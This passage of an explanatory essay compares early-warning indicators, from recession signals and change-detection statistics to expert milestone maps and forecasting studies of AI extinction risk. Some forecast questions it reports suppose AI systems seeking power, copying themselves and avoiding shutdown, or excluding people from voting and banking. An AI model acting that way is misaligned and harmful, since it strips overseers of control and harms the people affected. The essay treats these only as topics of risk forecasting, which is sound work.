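No dated recession has followed. In August 2026, the NBER's averages of completed business cycles still ended in 2020. They would omit a recession that had begun but not ended, but YCharts' *NBER-based US Recession Indicators from the Period following the Peak* shows no recession in March 2026. FRED's *Dates of U.S. recessions as inferred by GDP-based recession indicator*, which uses a formula applied to GDP rather than a committee's decisions, shows none in any quarter from the first quarter of 2025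 through the first quarter of 2026.

The Sahm signal was therefore a false alarm, unless the committee changes its mind very late. The start of the inversion was also a false alarm, using any window of up to three years. With a two-year window, the last inverted months of 2024 can't be scored until late 2026. If no recession follows them by then, eight of ten lasting inversions since the mid-1960s will have been followed by a recession within two years, still far above the 37% expected for months picked at random.

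The Sahm rule, which is triggered by a rise in unemployment, was wrong in the same episode as the rule that forecasts a year ahead. Fewer things can go wrong between a late signal and the event, but a late signal can still respond to something else. The Sahm rule depends on unemployment rising because people lose jobs, so it can fail when unemployment rises for another reason.

### The price of certainty

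An observer can also get earlier or later signals from a single indicator by moving its threshold. For the debt service ratio, a threshold of 1.8 points above average caught about two thirds of crises within three years. Quartz's *Could this red flag have saved us from these massive bank failures?* quotes analysts at the Bank for International Settlements, who regard a rapid rise above 6% as a very strong sign that a crisis may be imminent. Waiting for the higher figure gives the observer more certainty that a crisis is coming but less warning.

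Quickest-change detection, a branch of statistics, puts a price on that wait. Suppose an analyst reads an indicator every month, and at some unknown date the process behind it changes. For each reading $x$, the analyst calculates

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $p_1(x)$ is the probability of that reading after the change and $p_0(x)$ its probability before. The result is positive if the reading fits the new situation better. The analyst adds up these scores month by month, resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches some level $h$. This procedure, known as CUSUM, dates from 1954.

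After the change, the total grows on average by $D$ a month, so the alarm comes after roughly $h/D$ months. $D$ is the information per observation, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits.

Before the change, the total tends to drift down, but a run of unusual readings can push it up to $h$ by chance. The ratio inside the logarithm has an average of exactly 1 when nothing has changed. A quantity that starts at 1, can't be negative and has an average of 1 can reach $e^h$ with a probability of at most $1/e^h$. The average time between false alarms, $T$, is therefore at least about $e^h$. Setting $h = \ln T$ gives

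$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln T}{D}$$

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that no other method can do substantially better when false alarms are rare.

Suppose the change raises the indicator's average by half of its usual month-to-month standard deviation. If readings are normally distributed, each month provides 0.125 nats of information, which is half the square of that shift. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds $\ln 10 / 0.125$, or about 18 months, to the delay.

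The formula leaves out some constants, so it exaggerates the total delay when false alarms are fairly frequent. A standard refinement for normal readings gives shorter delays but a similar price for each step:

| Average time between false alarms | Delay, simple formula | Delay, refined formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months (about 8 years) | 37 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 months (about 83 years) | 55 months | 31 months |
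| 10,000 months (about 830 years) | 74 months | 49 months |

These delays are counted from the change, so the lead time is the time left between the alarm and the event. If the change comes three years before the event, the refined figures give 21 months of warning at the setting with a false alarm every 8 years, and 5 months at the setting with one every 83 years. At the strictest setting, the alarm comes more than a year after the event.

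Better data can shorten the wait for certainty. If a less noisy measurement made the same change equal to a full standard deviation, the information would quadruple to 0.5 nats a month, and a tenfold cut in false alarms would add less than 5 months of delay. Adding a second, independent indicator as good as the original would instead halve the added delay to about 9 months. These figures assume a sudden change, independent readings and known probabilities before and after the change. A gradual change provides less information at the start, so the delay would be longer.

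### The same ranking with different lead times

Two indicators can look equally good on one measure but give very different amounts of warning. In one example, from the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe trained 30 small neural networks that differed only in their random starting points and recorded when each one learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the same text. The ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

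One signal was the internal change mentioned earlier, the formation of a component that looks back at the preceding piece of text. The other was a fall in the network's overall prediction error below a threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight to make this signal perform as well as possible. Both ranked the networks almost perfectly by when the ability would appear, each with a correlation of 0.977. But the internal change came a median of 975 steps before the ability, while the fall in error came a median of only 50 steps before it and, in the worst case, 25 steps after. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

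The better signal was also the one that Howe made give false alarms. It gave ten in ten runs, as noted earlier, because Howe used an artificial language in which looking back at the preceding item also helped with ordinary prediction. The internal change therefore appeared even in networks that could not acquire the ability.

A combined rule fixed this by requiring both the internal change and an early improvement in the network's behaviour at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the ten misleading runs, but with so few runs, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. In networks that could learn the ability in that language, the rule gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning. As with debt and property prices, each part of the rule excluded some of the cases in which the other could give a false alarm.

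The warning time measured in one setting did not always carry over to another. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, the gap between signal and ability more than doubled, so a forecaster who expected the earlier gap of 975 steps would have been wrong. The signal's relative timing stayed fairly constant, at about 84% of the steps it took for the ability to appear, and a forecast based on that proportion would have done well.

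A related experiment shows that removing false alarms can make a signal fragile. Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. Howe built a forecaster for this delayed improvement that used several measurements to avoid false alarms. Under familiar conditions, it gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps. It failed when Howe changed the training method, because the measurements that had suppressed false alarms no longer related to the outcome in the same way. A simpler signal still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly worry that new bank regulation may break the historical patterns their thresholds depend on.

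Howe is the preprint's only author, and its lead-time experiments used very small networks and tested a single ability. Howe also examined public models of up to about a billion parameters, from two developers, and found that the internal change came before the ability in those models too. Because Howe ran these checks, they are not an independent replication, and with only one training run for each setup, they could not test whether the signal forecasts when the ability will appear in an individual run. Readers can check the predictions Howe registered in advance, but they are in a public repository that Howe controls, which is weaker than registration with a third party.

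### Why past successes are not enough

Howe could find the false alarms only by training networks that would never acquire the ability. Studies of past technological change often leave out the equivalent cases. They include only technologies that succeeded and present the features that commonly preceded success as warning signs. This method can measure a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate, because the event happened in every case.

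An indicator can have a high hit rate and still be a weak signal, because the hit rate doesn't count false alarms. Suppose a historian examines 20 technologies that changed society and finds that investment surged beforehand in 18 of them, a hit rate of 90%. Suppose investment also surged in 90 of 180 technologies that came to little, a false-alarm rate of 50%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.8, and just 18 of the 108 surges, or 17%, preceded a transformation.

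*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a collection of early signs in this way. It took 25 AI research topics that had matured by 2024 and searched earlier papers for obscure ideas that later became important to them. An idea stayed in only if its share of the papers kept growing and in 2024 was at least 20% above its earlier peak. After expert checks, 66 signals remained. The collection is suited to its purpose, which is to test whether AI systems can identify the precursors of a known topic. It can't show how often an obscure, growing idea becomes important, because it excludes ideas that looked just as promising and then faded.

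Indicators chosen because they fit past cases can look more reliable than they are. If someone tests 20 useless indicators, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The fairest test is therefore how an indicator performs on cases that occurred after it was proposed. Since the economist Campbell Harvey described the yield curve's link to growth in his 1986 dissertation, an inverted yield curve has preceded all four US recessions, including the one caused by the pandemic, and given one prominent false alarm. The Sahm rule, proposed in 2019, looked almost perfect on earlier data. It has had only two tests since then, and was right in 2020 and wrong in 2024.

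## How to rate indicators for an event that has never happened

Transformative AI has no past cases to count, so researchers rate its possible signals by expert judgement. In one method, they ask experts which advances in AI depend on which others, then watch for those that would make many more possible. In another, they ask forecasters how much the answers to specific questions would change their estimate of a distant outcome.

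### Milestones that many others depend on

Coal miners once relied on canaries to warn them of dangerous air. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, borrow the name for milestones in AI research which suggest that much more progress is about to become possible. Once someone has chosen an event to watch for, their method has three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event. Few people are trained to say what leads to human-level AI, so the questions should stay close to what each expert knows. A machine-learning researcher can describe where current methods fail, and a psychologist can describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone.
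2. The experts draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They settle disagreements through a mediated discussion and, if necessary, a vote.
3. They pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, along with any bottleneck that blocks the only route to an important later milestone. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. They drew the milestones from interviews with 25 experts. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, an earlier version of the work from 2020, reports that nine of the experts worked in machine learning and five in computer science with a specialism in AI. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists,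 two mathematicians, and one person each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuroinformatics and engineering.

One question was what deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do. The answers yielded 34 milestones, ranging from grammar and answering questions about images to common sense, causal reasoning and conscious perception.

The experts took no part in the second and third steps. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and describe it as "far from definitive". For example, they drew an arrow from compact representations to *flexible memory*, because a system has to compress what it perceives before it can store it. Five more arrows lead from flexible memory to learning from changing data, learning continually, reinterpreting old data, analogical reasoning, and acting in environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned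 them. They argue that a system can do these things well only if it can store what it has learned, find it again and, in most of the five cases, revise it.

They chose three canaries:

- *Symbol-like representations* are abstract, separate representations of the parts of an input, to which a system can attach symbols. On the map, they support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
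- *Flexible memory* is the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge.
- *Positing unobservables* is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or somebody's intentions.

The 2020 version had only the first two, although it started from the same list of milestones. Whoever runs the exercise judges how many arrows a milestone needs to count as a canary.

### Did the milestones give warning?

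If high-level machine intelligence cannot arrive without a certain milestone, that milestone has a hit rate of 100%. But most arrows on Cremer and Whittlestone's map mean only that progress on one milestone makes progress on another more likely, and the map gives no false-alarm rates or lead times. The method assumes some delay between a canary (an early-warning milestone) and what follows. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that this delay could be very short, and suggest adding timescales to later maps.

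AI systems have clearly reached some of the milestones since 2021. Language models write grammatical sentences and solve difficult mathematical problems, both of which depend on symbol-like representations according to the map. It is much harder to tell when AI systems acquired those representations, or whether they have, because they would be inside a neural network and the paper gives no test for them. Networks may have formed them without anyone noticing, or grammar and mathematics may never have depended on them as the map suggests. Either way, an observer following the map would probably have noticed the later abilities before the canary that was supposed to predict them.

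Reasonable observers could also disagree about whether AI has achieved flexible memory. Current systems can save notes and search them later, which fits part of the definition, but the underlying network usually stays fixed after training. A milestone like this can't work as a signal until someone specifies what would count as reaching it.

Cremer and Whittlestone expect the method to work better for narrower, nearer-term events. Their hypothetical example is the use of AI to manipulate voters. Researchers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. If they said that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, language experts would map the advances that could make bots more convincing. This map would be easier to check because the event is better defined and the obstacles already exist.

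They also favour a low threshold for naming a canary, because they would rather monitor some milestones needlessly than miss an important one. This is the same choice of threshold as in the previous section, but without error rates to guide it. Needless monitoring wastes attention, and a good map of what AI still lacks could also help researchers build it faster.

### From milestones to questions with answers

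The Forecasting Research Institute has developed an approach that avoids much of this vagueness. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned experts' ideas into questions with exact criteria, then asked forecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They defined this as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

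McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or on risks to humanity's survival, and three were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term forecasting questions. Each interviewee first gave a probability of human extinction. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot if they happened. After choosing the best one, they repeated the exercise for later dates, usually assuming that the earlier event had happened. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is a *conditional tree*. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

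A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have excluded large numbers of people from ordinary life. Any of several events would count, such as AI systems in one country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI would cause extinction, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few questions from the list. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

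### How the score works

McCaslin and colleagues score each question by its *value of information*, which here means how much the answer is expected to improve a forecast. (Its value for a decision is a different quantity.) Write $U$ for the outcome, extinction by 2100, and $c$ for a "yes" to the question. The score compares the forecaster's probability after each answer with the probability before it:

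$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,K\big(P(U|c),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,K\big(P(U|\text{not } c),\,P(U)\big)$$

$K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new probability $q$ and an old probability $p$, it is

$$K(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The highest possible score belongs to a question whose answer settles the matter completely. It equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with:

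$$\text{VOI}_{\max} = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Dividing the score by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. It also allows comparisons between people who start from very different probabilities.

One superforecaster's answers to the question about exclusion from ordinary life make a good example. This person put extinction at 0.1%, gave "yes" a 0.5% chance, and would raise the estimate to 10% after a "yes". Those figures imply that a "no" would lower it to about 0.05%. The score then comes from four steps:

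- A "yes" has a divergence of 0.367 nats. Multiplied by its 0.5% chance, this contributes 0.00183.
- A "no" has a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Its chance is 99.5%, so it contributes about 0.00015.
- The total is 0.00198 nats.
- The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791 nats, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

That is a very high score, but over 90% of it comes from the 1 in 200 chance that the answer is "yes". A "no" is almost certain, and would lower the forecaster's estimate from 0.1% to 0.05%.

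### The scores

The table gives the average scores for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems exclude many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
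| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, experts agree that making AI safe is very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
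| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (a question from a forecasting platform) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues had the superforecasters score ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview-based questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as those from the platforms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

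The advantage is less impressive than it sounds. The interview-based questions due by 2030 still averaged only 1.2% of the maximum. Most had also passed a first round of quick scoring by the same superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen by popularity. Platform users mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, so we should expect a deliberate search for informative questions to do better.

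Both of the highest averages also depend heavily on one person. Without the forecaster in the worked example, the average for the question about exclusion would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because, in a small sample, one unusual opinion may represent a real group in a larger population. They also resampled the answers to see which rankings held up. Among the questions with later deadlines, the one about power-seeking AI held up best, ranking above the others 87% of the time. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

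### Informative answers can come too late

The question that scored highest with the superforecasters can resolve "yes" only after AI has killed over a million people and experts have had time to judge the world's response. The second-highest question requires mass exclusion from voting, money or some other part of normal life. A "yes" to either question might still help prevent extinction, but it would come too late to prevent the harm the question describes. Transformative AI might well have arrived by then too.

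The score doesn't reflect this problem because its formula leaves out lead time. Of the two invented signals of transformative AI in the first section, the early one scores about 11% of the maximum and the late one about 78%. The late signal would score the same even if it appeared the day before the event.

The worried experts' answers show the same tension, with questions resolving by 2030 averaging 0.63% of the maximum score and those with deadlines from 2040 to 2070 averaging 5.9%. The experts therefore expected to learn about nine times as much from the later questions, but would have to wait decades for the answers. The superforecasters' averages for the interview-based questions were much closer, at 1.2% and 1.5%. Someone planning a response could first decide how much warning the response needs, then discard every question that would be answered too late and rank the rest by score.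 A question's deadline is a rough guide, since a "yes" can come well before it and nobody knows how soon the event would follow.

Choosing extinction as the target also changes which questions look useful. The question of whether AI will match human intelligence by 2040 scored only 0.14% with the superforecasters, but its answer would help a great deal in predicting when AI might transform society. The question about aligned AI is even harder to carry over. A "yes" would mean a world with no capable, aligned AI by 2070, but that world might have dangerous AI or no highly capable AI, which are nearly opposite outcomes for someone watching for transformative AI. After a "yes", the experts would on average multiply their estimate of extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8, perhaps because they were thinking of a world without highly capable AI.

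### What would change each side's mind

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports on an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In such a project, people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median member of the worried group worked 31.

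The median worried participant began with a 25% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments had mostly failed to persuade the sceptics, but a real demonstration would move them. Several more years of progress without such a finding would reassure the worried group.

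On most other questions, the two groups wanted different evidence. The sceptics found questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways most informative, while the worried group learned most from questions about whether researchers were learning to align AI. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities did little to explain the disagreement. Both groups found it highly informative to learn whether their peers would change their minds. This is a risky indicator because people who are watching one another may react late, or all react to the same mistake.

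Even one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 1% chance to an answer that would raise it to 12%. If the sceptics had thought convincing evidence was likely to appear by 2030, they would already have been more worried.

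The two sides disagreed much less about whether very capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The project was designed to explain disagreement about catastrophe, so a topic that did not divide the groups, such as AI's economic effects, could still be a good signal of transformative AI.

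A signal can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. The experts in the conditional-trees study would raise their estimate of extinction if AI systems excluded many people from ordinary life. But the worried group in the adversarial collaboration, which overlapped with those experts, would lower its estimate after a series of escalating disasters caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in a reply to a reader that this was mostly because the group expected such disasters to make governments and companies take the danger more seriously. The institute suggests that mass exclusion might not provoke the same reaction, but notes that only four to six experts answered each question. Forecasters who predict how a signal would change their estimate therefore also have to predict how other people would respond to it.

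### Predicted and actual changes of mind

All these scores depend on forecasters knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as questions begin to resolve in 2030, but their study already gives some reasons to doubt that forecasters know.

The superforecasters gave their main forecasts in July 2023, and seven of them answered a follow-up survey that began in February 2024. By then, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, years before any of the questions was due to resolve. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they may have changed their minds because of events in those months or because they had thought through different scenarios. The question scores did not capture either possible cause.

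The follow-up survey also asked about combinations of four high-scoring questions. If all four had the worrying answer, the group's average estimate would rise by a factor of 10.7. In the earlier surveys, the question about a million deaths appeared to multiply the risk by 23 on its own. Much of the difference may come from the averaging. The figure of 23 is the mean of each person's own multiplier, so one forecaster who makes a huge jump from a tiny starting probability can dominate it, while the figure of 10.7 comes from averaging the probabilities before calculating the multiplier. Multiplying the published effects of several signals could therefore greatly overestimate their combined strength, especially if the signals tend to appear together.

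People may be even worse at predicting what would persuade someone else. To help choose questions for the main survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked five people who knew the worried experts' views well which questions those experts would find informative. For questions resolving by 2030, the five people's ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own scores, although they did moderately well on questions resolving later. A government that asks its advisers what evidence would convince the public, or another government, could be misled in the same way.

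Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration will also resolve in 2030. The answers will show which side made better short-term forecasts, but the institute leaves open how much that should increase trust in the same side's forecasts for 2100.

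## Whether to act on an early signal or wait for a later one

Whether to act on an early signal of transformative AI or wait for a more reliable one depends on how accurate the signals are, how burdensome preparing is, and how much a late start can still achieve. A small model shows how these factors interact.

### Five policies compared

The model uses the two invented signals from the first section. The event has a base rate of 20%. The early signal has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, while the late signal has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Their errors are independent, so an early false alarm does not make a late one more likely.

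The remaining numbers are invented too. The event does 100 units of harm if nobody has prepared. Preparing costs 10 units, whether or not the event follows. Preparation averts 80% of the harm if it starts by the early signal, but only 20% if it starts at the late signal, because most responses would then take effect after the event.

Take 1,000 possible futures, of which 200 contain the event. A government that acts only on the early signal has three costs:

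- It prepares in 380 futures, which costs 3,800.
- The event occurs in 140 of those, and preparation leaves 20 units of harm each time, or 2,800 in total.
- The event occurs in another 60 futures without the early signal and does its full harm, or 6,000 in total.

That makes 12,600, or 12.6 per future. A government that waits for the late signal prepares in only 206 futures and misses only 10 events. But 80 units of harm remain in each of the 190 events it catches, so its average cost is 18.3. The table gives the averages for all five policies, with rounded figures:

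| Policy | Cost of preparing | Remaining harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare at once | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Act on the early signal | 3.8 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| Wait for the late signal | 2.1 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| Act on whichever comes first | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 |

The last policy has the lowest cost, but by a small margin. The late signal catches 57 of the 60 events that the early one misses, but preparing that late prevents only 20 units of harm, at a cost of 10. Assuming that the signals err independently has little effect on the result. If the late signal missed only events that the early one had also missed, and gave false alarms only where the early one had, the policy's cost would still be about 12.1.

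A simple rule explains most of these results. Write $p$ for the probability of the event when the government makes its choice, $c$ for the cost of preparing, $H$ for the harm and $a$ for the share of it that preparing averts. Preparing is better than never preparing if

$$p > \frac{c}{aH}$$

An early start is therefore worthwhile when the probability is above 12.5%, and a late start only when it is above 50%. The early signal raises the probability to 37%, which is enough to justify an early start. Without the signal, the probability is about 10%, which is too low. A government that won't act until it is at least 50% sure is using the right threshold for a late start, but that threshold is four times too high for an early one.

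### When the answer changes

Because the numbers are invented, it matters how far they can move before a different policy becomes the cheapest. Each row of this table changes one number and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | Never | At once | Early signal | Late signal | Whichever first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| Base rate of 5% | 5 | 11 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
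| Base rate of 40% | 40 | 18 | 22.2 | 36.3 | 21.1 |
| Preparing costs 2 | 20 | 6 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| Preparing costs 30 | 20 | 34 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| Late start averts 70% | 20 | 14 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Early false-alarm rate of 60% | 20 | 14 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 14.5 |

Waiting for the late signal is better than acting on the early one only if a late start averts more than about half of the harm. For waiting to be better than acting on whichever signal comes first, a late start has to avert about two thirds of the harm, which is close to the 80% that an early start averts. A government that prefers to wait is therefore assuming that it can still avert most of the harm in the time left.

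The base rate matters just as much. Acting on whichever signal comes first has the lowest expected loss of the five policies for base rates between about 6.5% and 27%. Below that range, waiting for the late signal is better, and above it, preparing at once is better. The superforecasters and worried experts in the previous section differed far more than this about the risk of extinction, so people may well disagree about when to act even if they agree about every signal.

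The last row shows that a poor signal may not be worth waiting for. With a false-alarm rate of 60%, the early signal is so common that its absence lowers the probability only to about 16%. That is still above the 12.5% needed to justify starting early, so the government should prepare whether or not the signal appears.

This analysis assumes that preparing is a single yes-or-no decision, and that money spent and harm suffered can be measured on the same scale. A government that gives catastrophe more weight than its average harm implies would act on weaker signals.

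### What waiting is worth

Waiting to see whether either signal appears costs the government 12.1, while preparing now costs 14 and never preparing costs 20. Waiting therefore saves 1.9 compared with preparing now, the better of the other two options.

Economists call the benefit of waiting to learn more quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to undo, and there is something to learn by waiting. A government has no reason to delay an action it can undo without loss, because it can act now and reverse course later.

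The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to independent work by Claude Henry in the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undisturbed. A developer who waits can still build if the area turns out to be worth little, but one who builds first can't restore the area if it turns out to be valuable. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that the chance to learn more therefore strengthens the case for postponing development.

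Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty applies similar reasoning to business. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, and should count that loss as part of the factory's cost. So a project may be worth postponing even if it is expected to make money. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two versions of option value are related.

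Doing nothing can also be irreversible, so this reasoning isn't a general case for caution about acting. Waiting leaves the land unchanged in Arrow and Fisher's problem, but waiting to limit pollution may let an ecosystem collapse. A government can lift limits that turn out to be unnecessary, but it can't reverse the collapse, so the chance to learn favours acting first. With transformative AI, both acting and waiting can be irreversible, because money spent on preparing may be gone for good and the change itself is practically irreversible by definition.

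The model compares the value of the late signal's information with the effectiveness lost by waiting for it. Suppose the early signal has just appeared, so that the event has a probability of 37%. Preparing now would cost 17.4 on average. If a late start worked as well as an early one, waiting for the late signal would cost only 12.5, because the government would avoid preparing for most false alarms. The late signal's information is therefore worth 4.9. But a late start averts only 20% of the harm instead of 80%, which adds 21 to the cost of waiting. Overall, waiting costs about 16 more than preparing now, so the government should act on the early signal. It was right not to prepare sooner, because waiting until then did not make preparation less effective.

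The case for waiting also assumes what Hanemann calls independent learning, meaning that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Some evidence about AI, such as published research, does arrive this way, but other evidence appears only if somebody has already acted, for example by setting up a team to test unreleased systems. A government that postpones that kind of action may wait for years without learning much.

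### Evacuating before a hurricane

Hurricane evacuation is the closest case that researchers have studied in detail. A storm may or may not strike, moving people or ships takes a day or more, and the forecast improves as the storm approaches. In the usual analysis, an official prepares if doing so costs less than the expected loss. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, object that this rule ignores the value of the next forecast.

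In their model, an official chooses every six hours between preparing and waiting. Set the avoidable loss from an unprepared strike at 1. Write $c(t)$ for the cost of preparing when $t$ hours remain, and $q_k$ for the probability that the storm will be in position $k$ six hours from now. The expected cost $V$ of the storm is then

$$V = \min\Big\{c(t),\ \sum_k q_k V_k\Big\}$$

The first term is the cost of preparing now, and the second is the average cost of waiting, assuming the official chooses well at every later step. The calculation starts from storms that have reached the target, where $V = 1$, and works backwards.

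Lederer (2008), in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, reports that Regnier and Harr took their probabilities from 538 Atlantic storms between 1950 and 2002. They set the cost of preparing at a tenth of the avoidable loss as long as enough time remained to finish preparing. After that, the cost rose towards the full loss.

Planning for the next forecast cut the official's expected cost by up to 6% at Norfolk, Virginia, and up to 8% at Galveston, Texas, compared with an official who also reconsidered every six hours but never planned ahead. In 10,000 simulated storms, it reduced false alarms by about a quarter but led to slightly more late preparations and strikes on unprepared targets. The savings were largest for preparations that take 24 to 60 hours, when waiting another 6 to 12 hours often brings a much better forecast.

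An example in Regnier and Harr's *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* shows why the probability of a strike isn't enough to decide when to act. A strong hurricane is due to reach a city in 36 hours, with a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds. If the city is Miami, the forecast will hardly improve over the next 12 hours, but if it is Norfolk, the forecast will improve a great deal because the storm may turn away from the coast. Regnier and Harr suggest that it could be right to evacuate Miami at once and wait 12 hours in Norfolk.

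To see why, suppose that evacuating costs 10 now or 20 in a rush 12 hours later, and that an unprepared strike costs 100. If the Norfolk official will know by then whether the storm is coming, waiting costs 20 in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 6, compared with 10 for evacuating now. The Miami official will know no more by then, so waiting only raises the cost from 10 to 20. An official who considered only the 30% chance of a strike would evacuate both cities immediately.

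In the same work, Regnier and Harr estimated how many false alarms come with acting early. They set the threshold for acting so that the official would catch 90% of strikes. For a preparation that takes 24 hours, false alarms made up 36% of all threatening storms at Norfolk and 48% at Miami. These are shares of every storm with more than a 1% chance of striking, including those that did strike, so they slightly understate the false-alarm rate as defined earlier. The figures hardly changed beyond about 40 hours.

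That plateau may come from their storm model, which used only historical tracks and had, by their account, very low skill. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) used real forecasts from the 2014 to 2018 seasons and found substantial gains at longer lead times. For some regions and decisions made 48 to 72 hours ahead, every six hours cut from the required lead time can lower the false-alarm rate by more than 10%, or nearly 2% per hour.

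Officials who need several days' notice of a hurricane must accept many false alarms. According to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, an official who tolerates at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike must expect at least 76% of evacuations to be unnecessary, and over 90% in some places. Even if only 24% of evacuations are needed, evacuating pays for itself as long as each needed evacuation saves a little over four times what an evacuation costs.

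The other option is to prepare faster. Kim and Bickel point out that investing in quicker evacuation lets officials wait for better information before acting. If large population centres needed 48 hours' notice instead of 72, it could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average, according to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*.

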